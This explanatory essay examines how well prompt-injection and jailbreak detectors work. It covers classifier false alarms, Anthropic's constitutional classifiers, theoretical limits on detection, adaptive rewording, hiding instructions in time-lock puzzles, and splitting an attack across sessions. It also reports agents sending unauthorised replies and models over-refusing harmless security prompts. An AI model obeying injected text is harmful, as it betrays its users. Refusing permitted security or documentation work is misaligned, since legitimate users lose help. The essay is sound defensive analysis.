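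Prompts that try to persuade the model are the closest match to human fraud, but there is less evidence about how well detectors catch them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that reads a model's activations, on 100 such prompts, which language models had produced by paraphrasing harmful requests persuasively. They set its threshold to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. Depending on the model whose activations it read, MTK caught 41% to 60% of the persuasive prompts and 73% to 96% of 80 jailbreaks collected from the internet. The samples are small, but the difference is consistent with detectors learning to recognize well-known jailbreaks better than persuasion.

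### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test made up of harmless prompts that contain words common in injections, such as "ignore". Four open-source classifiers labelled less than 60% of the prompts correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Such words are common in technical writing. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how a model trained to resist injections refused software documentation because the text explained how to ignore differences in spacing.

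Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five classifiers on ordinary harmless prompts, on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words, and on the same 113 prompts with the trigger words removed. The table gives the false-alarm rates.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
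| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The gap between the first two columns may overstate the effect of trigger words, because the prompts also differ in other ways. Removing the words, which is a fairer test, cut ProtectAI's false alarm rate by 30 percentage points and left Prompt Guard 2 with hardly any false alarms. But Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the prompts and Deepset almost all of them, so trigger words can't explain most of their errors.

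The subject of a prompt can also cause false alarms. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts or similar topics from public datasets. Their best classifier flagged 31% of them, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. The ordinary test did not reveal this problem. The classifier's F1 score there, a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.99 out of 1.

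They also tried a simple list of suspicious words and patterns. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of a larger set of harmless security-related prompts. Khodayari and Acharya's phrase search of the web produced the same kind of false alarm.

A stricter threshold would not have solved this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three kinds of classifier, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of the 872 prompts. In one training run, about a third of the harmless security-related prompts received an attack score of at least 0.9, so they were not borderline cases. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on look-alikes the researchers wrote, but many false alarms remained on the prompts from public datasets.

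Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, and someone asking for recipes would see far fewer false alarms. People who work on security are the most likely to write such prompts.

### Looking for a harmful subject

The classifiers in the table look mainly for the style of an attack, such as an attempt to override instructions. Other classifiers look for a harmful subject, such as weapons, however the prompt is worded. Fomin compared Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attack style, with its Llama Guard, which looks for harmful subjects.

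| Type of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 flagged | Llama Guard flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard caught nearly all the harmful requests but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. This suggests that an elaborate story can hide a harmful subject from a classifier. But some jailbreaks in public collections contain no harmful request, which may partly explain the difference. Piet and colleagues had to add requests to the jailbreaks that lacked them.

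Trigger words seem to matter less to classifiers that look for harm. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts. On those with three trigger words, WildGuard flagged 2.7%, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and Granite 10.6%, compared with 53.9% for ProtectAI in the study by Li and colleagues. A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a classifier is good at catching injections, because ShieldGemma would get the same perfect score here if it never flagged anything.

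Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example of the subject-based approach. Their "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. A language model generates training examples from the rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. This version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

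*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a newer system that evaluates the answer together with the request. A detector that uses little compute monitors Claude's activations in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a more capable classifier. In a trial on a month of real traffic ending on 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so harmless queries that it flagged made up an even smaller share of the traffic.

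Anthropic reports that the new design's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than the new design.

Paid testers also attacked the system, making about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight. Testing of the older design found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find three or four on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably stronger, but these counts alone are weak evidence of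 that.

The tone of a request should matter less to a classifier that reads the answer. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can ask politely, invent an emergency or claim to be a professor, but a useful answer has to contain much the same instructions in each case, and the classifier can look for them. An attacker can still try to disguise the information, which is why Cunningham and colleagues judge the answer together with the request.

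This works best for information that is dangerous regardless of who asks for it. But the builder of a scam chatbot and an honest penetration tester may want the same code, and a classifier can't determine from the code who has permission to use it. The fake email about a reorganisation posed the same problem because its request looked like an ordinary office task.

The 0.05% figure also depends on the subject. Very few users ask about anything close to nerve agents, so even an imprecise classifier might rarely refuse a request. Chemists and biologists probably see more refusals than the average user.

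### What a fixed benchmark can show

A benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, is useful for comparing detectors and exposing specific faults. For example, a detector that flags most harmless prompts containing "ignore" has a real problem, even if its other scores are good. But a detector can also score well because of an accidental flaw in the test. In an early version of the test set in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were typically about 20 words long and the harmless documents about 120, so a classifier could label nearly all of them correctly by length alone. The researchers fixed this by placing the attacks inside documents.

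Accuracy can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded completely, so a program that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time.

A detector's false-alarm rate on a benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, but MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts largely corrected this, but MTK then caught fewer attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the activation-based detectors caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged over twelve attack types. If one prompt in a thousand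 were an attack, only about 4% of the alarms from a detector with those rates would be correct.

Small changes in configuration can also affect the result. Fomin had the same language model judge prompts under four sets of instructions. With one set, the model caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false alarms. With another, which told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% with 18.9% false alarms, and it flagged 91% of the harmless emails from one dataset.

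The most serious limitation is that the attacks in a fixed benchmark never change in response to the detector. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested AI agents against an automated attacker that could read each refusal and try something else. Its first message succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would have made the agents look almost perfectly safe. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

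Anthropic's paid testers also adapted their attacks, so their failures are more informative than a good score on a fixed list of attacks. Still, the people who join such a programme may not be the strongest attackers. No participant got an intermediate version of the system to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

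## Whether detection from wording can be robust

More varied training data would probably fix some of the faults in these detectors, but not all of them. Honest and malicious messages sometimes contain the same words, and an attacker can copy honest wording on purpose. This limits the accuracy of any detector that relies on wording alone, including future ones.

### The most a detector can achieve

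The limit depends on how much malicious and honest messages differ, which statisticians measure with the total variation distance. For any set of messages, such as all those that mention a deadline, one can compare the share of malicious messages that belong to it with the share of honest messages that do. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these shares that any set can produce. It is 0 if malicious and honest messages have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

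The messages that a detector flags are also a set, so the gap between its hit rate *h* and its false-alarm rate *f* can't be larger than the largest possible gap:

*h* − *f* ≤ total variation distance

The table gives invented figures for notices about a mailbox, some from a real IT office and some from phishers.

| Type of notice | Share of honest notices | Share of malicious notices | Gap in points |
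|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| With a deadline | 25% | 40% | +15 |
| With a deadline and a threat | 5% | 20% | +15 |

The best set is the last two rows, which contain 60% of the malicious notices and 30% of the honest ones, so the distance is 0.30. A detector that flags both types reaches the limit, but its false-alarm rate of 30% would make it useless in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit would allow a hit rate of up to 31%, but the real maximum is 4%. To reach it, the detector would flag a random fifth of the notices with a threat.

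Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive the limit on detection from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result, and show that the best possible detector attains it. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), a detector can catch 90% of its targets with 1% false alarms only if the distance between the two kinds of text is at least 0.89. Both papers are about telling AI-written text from human text, but the mathematics applies to any two kinds of text.

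Nobody knows the total variation distance between real scams and real business email, because it is extremely difficult to estimate from samples. A company therefore can't use the limit to work out how good its filter could become. The limit does show that an adaptive attacker, who controls the malicious column of the table, can reduce the performance of every possible detector at once by making that column more like the honest one.

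### Identical words from different senders

A detector that reads only the message can't distinguish an honest sender from a dishonest one if both write exactly the same thing. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends this point to agents that act on what they read. One of its examples is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. A fraudulent version is a problem because the approval is false, not because the email contains an instruction. The text is the same whether or not the approval is real.

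If the agent pays such a refund with probability *p*, it pays the fraudster with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would lack the same information.

This theorem applies only if everything the agent can observe, including its memory and the results of any checks, is identical in the two cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that such a pair of cases exists for every agent, so the theorem is weaker than their title. They also point out that further verification can remove the ambiguity. An agent that could look up the approval in the department's own records would see different evidence in the two cases.

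Another test used 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails, written by a language model, that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause was a claim that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act. In the other, it was a neutral remark, for example that an automated reply would be fine. Two generations of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance.

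Those scores don't demonstrate the mathematical limit, because the versions differed, and a classifier trained on such pairs might learn to separate them. But it would be detecting claims of permission, some of which are true. Whether the assistant should reply depends on what its user has asked for, which the email doesn't contain.

The false claim of permission also had little effect on the agent. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. If a detector had removed every such claim, the agent would still have sent most of the unauthorised replies.

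### What an attacker loses by dropping a cue

An attacker who copies honest wording may have to give up some pressure or appeal. In Meincke and colleagues' drug experiment, compliance was 35.3% without a persuasive cue and 51.3% with one. Suppose a detector blocks a share *d* of the messages that contain the cue and none of the others. At these rates, an attacker who keeps the cue succeeds 51.3% × (1 − *d*) of the time, and one who drops it succeeds 35.3% of the time.

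| Share of cue messages blocked | Success with the cue | Success without it | Better choice for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.3% | 35.3% | Keep the cue |
| 20% | 41.0% | 35.3% | Keep the cue |
| 31.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% | Either |
| 50% | 25.7% | 35.3% | Drop the cue |
| 90% | 5.1% | 35.3% | Drop the cue |

An attacker does better without the cue once *d* exceeds 1 − 35.3/51.3, or about 31%. Improving the detector beyond that point has no further effect, because the attacker has stopped using the cue. Detecting a cue can at most remove the advantage it gives the attacker. In this example, that would reduce successful attacks by about 31%, a worthwhile reduction, but more than a third of attempts would still succeed.

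Detection should lead attackers to abandon the weakest cues first, because a lower detection rate is enough to cancel their benefit. That threshold is about 14% for scarcity, which raised compliance from 54% to 63%, and about 43% for commitment, which raised it from 47% to 83%.

These figures are illustrative. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows roughly what the detector blocks, loses nothing else by dropping the cue, makes one attempt, and faces no penalty if caught. It also assumes that the detector is equally likely to block messages that would have worked and messages that would have failed. The 35.3% comes from controls that usually kept the surrounding story. A plain request may succeed more often, in which case the attacker should drop the cue at an even lower detection rate.

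Penalties for blocked messages give the attacker a stronger reason to write plainly, but the plain message still works 35.3% of the time. Suppose the company closes the attacker's account whenever the detector blocks a message, and the attacker values the account as much as a successful attack. The threshold then falls from 31% to about 11%.

Repeated attempts make the defender's position worse. If each plain request had an independent 35.3% chance of success, five requests would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Attempts on the same model are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, a detector that only makes single messages less persuasive offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

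The detector still burdens honest users after it has worked. Once attackers stop claiming urgency, every urgent message the detector flags is a false alarm. The company can't simply turn the detector off, because claiming urgency would then work for attackers again.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied an early version of this contest in *Adversarial Classification*, modelling spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gives each word a weight, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate email. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and flags the email if the total passes a threshold.

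The spammer loses something with each change to the email and gains something if it gets through. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that bring the email's score below the filter's threshold with the least loss, and to make them only if that loss is smaller than the gain. The filter's designer can improve the filter by having it do this calculation in reverse. For each email that looks honest, the improved filter calculates which spam messages a spammer would have turned into that exact email, and takes into account how common those messages are.

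Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 honest emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The table gives the errors for a filter that weighted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed spam message.

| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed, of 481 | Honest emails flagged, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
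| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, but a filter designed to account for this did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. This is encouraging for people who build detectors, because an attacker who adapts predictably leaves a new pattern that the defender can look for.

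However, the recovery depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, the filter's training data is clean, and the spammer believes the filter is still the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both keep adapting in the word-adding version, the two sides' strategies never stabilized. Spammers adopted words that made an email look legitimate, and those words became signs of spam. Spammers then dropped them, and the words began to look legitimate again.

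The assumption that the attacker fully understands the filter matters less than it seems. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek instead assumed that the attacker has to learn about the filter, and showed on real spam data that such an attacker can learn enough about a simple filter to construct attacks.

### Differences that take too long to find

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit separate from total variation, which concerns whether honest and malicious messages differ at all. Even when they do, the difference can be one that a filter would take too long to discover.

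Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a long series of steps that more computers can't shorten. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

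The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one in, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, since a company that could afford to run a second, equally powerful model on every prompt might as well use that model instead. The proof's weak point is its model, which Ball and colleagues construct specially to unlock and obey hidden instructions. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have led to real losses before, such as a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took over $60 million.

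The theorem justifies caution about filters, but it is weak evidence about fraud. It shows that fast external filters can't protect every possible model, not that they must fail on the models people use or against a lie in plain English. It also covers only filters without access to the model's internal workings, so it doesn't apply to detectors that read a model's activations.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to judge from the answer. They note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are probably close to that case.

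### Lazy attackers and weaker wording

Many attackers come nowhere near these limits. The web injections that Khodayari and Acharya found were mostly copied from a few templates. A filter that blocks the common templates would stop many of these injections, and the attackers may never reword them. Even Nasr and colleagues, who got past every detector they tested, think detectors are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. Some scammers may want to keep an obvious cue, if Herley is right that an absurd story saves them from wasting time on skeptical people.

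This defence of detectors is stronger if we count the attacks blocked than if we count the money saved, because the attackers who adapt are presumably also the ones who choose valuable targets. A company could block 95% of the attacks it receives and still lose most of the money it would have lost without a detector. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack on a language model.

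Rewording can also make an attack less effective. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had a language model reword 91 prompt injections to evade detectors, then tested them on a small model. The reworded versions worked 15% to 20% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the originals. The wording that got past detectors apparently also made the model less likely to follow the injected instructions.

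Even if the reworded injections always got past the detector, an attacker would gain from using them only if it blocked more than about 50–60% of the originals. But Biswas used one automatic rewriter and one small target model, and chose the versions that best evaded the detector without considering whether they still persuaded. A patient human fraudster or a better rewriter might lose much less effectiveness when rewording.

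### Requests that an attacker can divide

An attacker can drop the urgency and the flattery, but still has to ask for something. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer won't edit an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product. The request can keep the total variation distance between phishing and honest emails high, however carefully the attacker copies everything else. If every phishing email had to ask for a password, and only 1% of honest emails from IT offices asked for one, the distance would be at least 0.99.

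*SIEVE* (2025), which describes a defence for AI agents, tests this idea. Another model received the defence's scoring rules and rewrote each injection to make the requested action seem relevant and necessary, but couldn't change the action itself. The attacks' success rate rose only from 5.94% to 7.5%, even though the attacker knew the scoring rules. However, the attacker got one rewrite per injection and couldn't revise it after a failure.

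This reply is stronger when the request is unusual. Real banks rarely ask for passwords, but people routinely call help desks because they can't log in. The Clorox caller's request would therefore have been very little help in detecting the fraud, and the same is true of the request in the fake email about a reorganisation.

An attacker can also divide an unusual request into ordinary ones, as the spies who used Claude Code did with their campaign. Suppose an attack requires four technical tasks, each of which appears in 30% of honest sessions. A detector that checks one task at a time can't flag any of them without also flagging 30% of honest sessions. If the tasks were independent, all four would appear together in only about 0.8% of honest sessions (0.3⁴), so a detector that examines the whole session could flag the combination with far fewer false alarms.

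They probably aren't independent, because an honest penetration tester does the same four tasks in the same order. Reading the whole session would distinguish attackers from students and ordinary programmers, but not from the penetration testers they pretend to be. An attacker may also spread the tasks over several accounts, so that no single session contains them all. The attacker still can't easily remove the request, but a detector has to collect enough of the conversation to recognise it.

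### More messages and more context

More text from the same sender usually helps. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if two sources of text differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of their messages approaches 1 as the collections grow. Suppose a cue appears independently in each message, with a probability of 60% for a fraudster and 40% for an honest person. One message gives a distance of 0.20. With 25 messages, flagging anyone who used the cue in more than half of them would catch about 85% of fraudsters and wrongly flag about 15% of honest people. With 101 messages, it would catch about 98% and wrongly flag about 2%.

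In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, halving the per-message difference between a fraudster's writing and an honest person's roughly quadruples the number of messages needed to tell them apart. If both follow exactly the same pattern, no number of messages is enough.

Evidence from wording builds up over many messages, which helps the defender in long frauds but does almost nothing against a single phishing email. Even in a romance fraud, the victim may have sent money before the evidence is strong, and the fraudster's habits may change. An attacker who opens a new account for each attempt also prevents the defender from connecting the messages.

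Context can include more than the sender's words. An email provider may know that a supposed colleague has never written from this address before, and an AI agent may have a record of its user's past requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that such history helps agents judge what their users have authorised, but they warn that an attacker who can influence the early exchanges may use them to prepare for a later request. Romance fraudsters also use early conversations to prepare their victims for later requests.

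### Whether filtering amounts to detecting lies

Many companies recommend an "AI firewall", a classifier that screens outside text before an agent reads it. OpenAI argues that detecting a fully developed attack this way is the same problem as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context.

This seems right for the email about the reorganisation. It was an attack because the recipient had never authorised any of it, and a filter could not detect that from the wording. The comparison is also discouraging because people who judge lies are right only about 54% of the time. But it doesn't apply equally to all prompt injections. An order to print "cabbage" five million times is not a lie, and a filter can identify it as unwelcome without any information about the sender.

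*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams on the web, saying it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison is misleading because fraud exploits human weaknesses such as trust and inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which cannot separate their user's instructions from other text. People can learn to be more careful, but only the developer can repair the model. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users and makes it seem acceptable that agents fall for scams.

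Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, give some support to the objection. They argue that training choices make models overconfident and obsequious, and that models lack a reflex to stop and check because of poor engineering. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer. No worker would do it, they write, but language models do the equivalent.

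The objection is right about what causes the failures and who should fix them. A developer who sells an agent that can read email and spend money can't excuse its failures by pointing out that people get fooled too. But the objection overstates the difference between models and people. Phishing training barely reduced failures in the large hospital trial, so human weaknesses aren't easy to fix either. Current commercial models also ignore nearly all of the crude orders that people plant on web pages. The attacks that still work best against these models, such as the reorganisation email, might also fool the drive-through worker.

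The disagreement matters less for the choice of defence. A company needs to limit what a deceived agent can do, whether the flaw is technical and has no complete repair or the agent is like a gullible employee.

### Checks that do not depend on wording

OpenAI's analogy is a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker or threaten them, and the employer expects this to work some of the time. The employer therefore caps refunds with ordinary software to limit how much one deceived worker can lose. The table compares several such checks for staff and for AI models.

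| What it checks | For staff | For an AI model | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Call the person back on a number already on file | Verify who holds the account | A changed number or a stolen account |
| Permission | Ask the manager who supposedly approved the request | Ask the user, or require proof of control over the system | Someone approves without looking closely |
| Amount | Cap refunds and payments | Cap spending per task and per day | Many small requests |
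| Destination | Pay only into accounts already on record | Block data going to unknown sites, or show it to the user first | A criminal's account gets onto the record |

A callback works because it adds evidence that the caller doesn't control. Suppose that real employees answer and confirm their request 95% of the time, and impostors manage to do so 2% of the time. A calmer tone or a cloned voice on the first call would not narrow that 93-point gap. The other 5% of real employees would need a slower way to prove who they are, which is a burden for someone who has lost their phone. The phone number on file also has to be trustworthy. In the Clorox case, the lawsuit alleges that the help desk changed the number on the account, after which a callback could have reached the impostor.

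Limits on amounts work even when every other check fails. If fraudsters talked a company's staff into 50 refunds a month and each refund was capped at $100, they would take at most $5,000 a month, however persuasive they were. A cap on each payment would also have stopped the escalation from small to large payments that He and colleagues saw. The company would need a daily or monthly limit as well, or a fraudster could repeat the small request.

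For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for combinations of what it calls a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to another site. One of its safeguards, Safe Url, detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. According to Nolan, ChatGPT's browser also has a "Watch mode" in which the user must confirm sensitive actions such as payments and messages.

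Confirmation has an advantage over a warning about suspicious wording, because it concerns the action instead of the story. A user who saw that an employee's home address was about to be sent to an unfamiliar site might stop, even if the email about the reorganisation had seemed normal. But confirmation also returns the decision to a person, which brings the usual base-rate problem. Someone who has approved 999 harmless requests may not read the next one very carefully. Confirmation will probably work best if the agent rarely asks for it.

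Removing the dangerous ability altogether avoids this problem. OpenAI announced an optional Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, 2026), which it describes as a setting for people at higher risk (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). The mode limits the requests ChatGPT can make to the web and outside services, which makes it harder for an injection to get data out (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode*). It also disables or restricts some useful features, so most users will presumably leave it off.

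David C recommends a more selective rule, which came from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't open the company's payroll, because the stranger couldn't. Some research systems instead restrict where the details of an action may come from, for example by taking a payee's account number only from the user's own records. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences of this type held up best against an attacker who kept adapting.

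These rules also produce false alarms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent cut off from all outside content would also ignore a genuine approval from the head of department. A supplier who really has changed banks would face the same problem. The trade-off between blocking fraud and getting work done remains under these rules, but it depends on facts that are harder to fake than a tone of voice.

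David C also advises developers to log what their systems do, including failed attempts to use a tool. An attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and the failed tries may reveal the attack before one succeeds. This partly addresses the problem of repeated attempts, if someone reads the logs.

Restrictions on actions are less useful against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and wants only an answer. Asking the user to confirm is pointless because the attacker would be confirming their own request. A model company could instead verify the identity of security professionals and reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for them. It could then refuse fewer honest defenders, because it would not have to rely on unsupported claims. This would also exclude some students and hobbyists who have no employer to vouch for them.

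A verified tester can still attack a system that no client has asked them to test. The company could ask for proof that the user controls the target, for example by having them place a code on the server for the model to look up. Many of the attackers in Talos's logs claimed to own their targets, and this check would have tested that claim directly. It would not stop someone who had already broken into the server and could place the code there.
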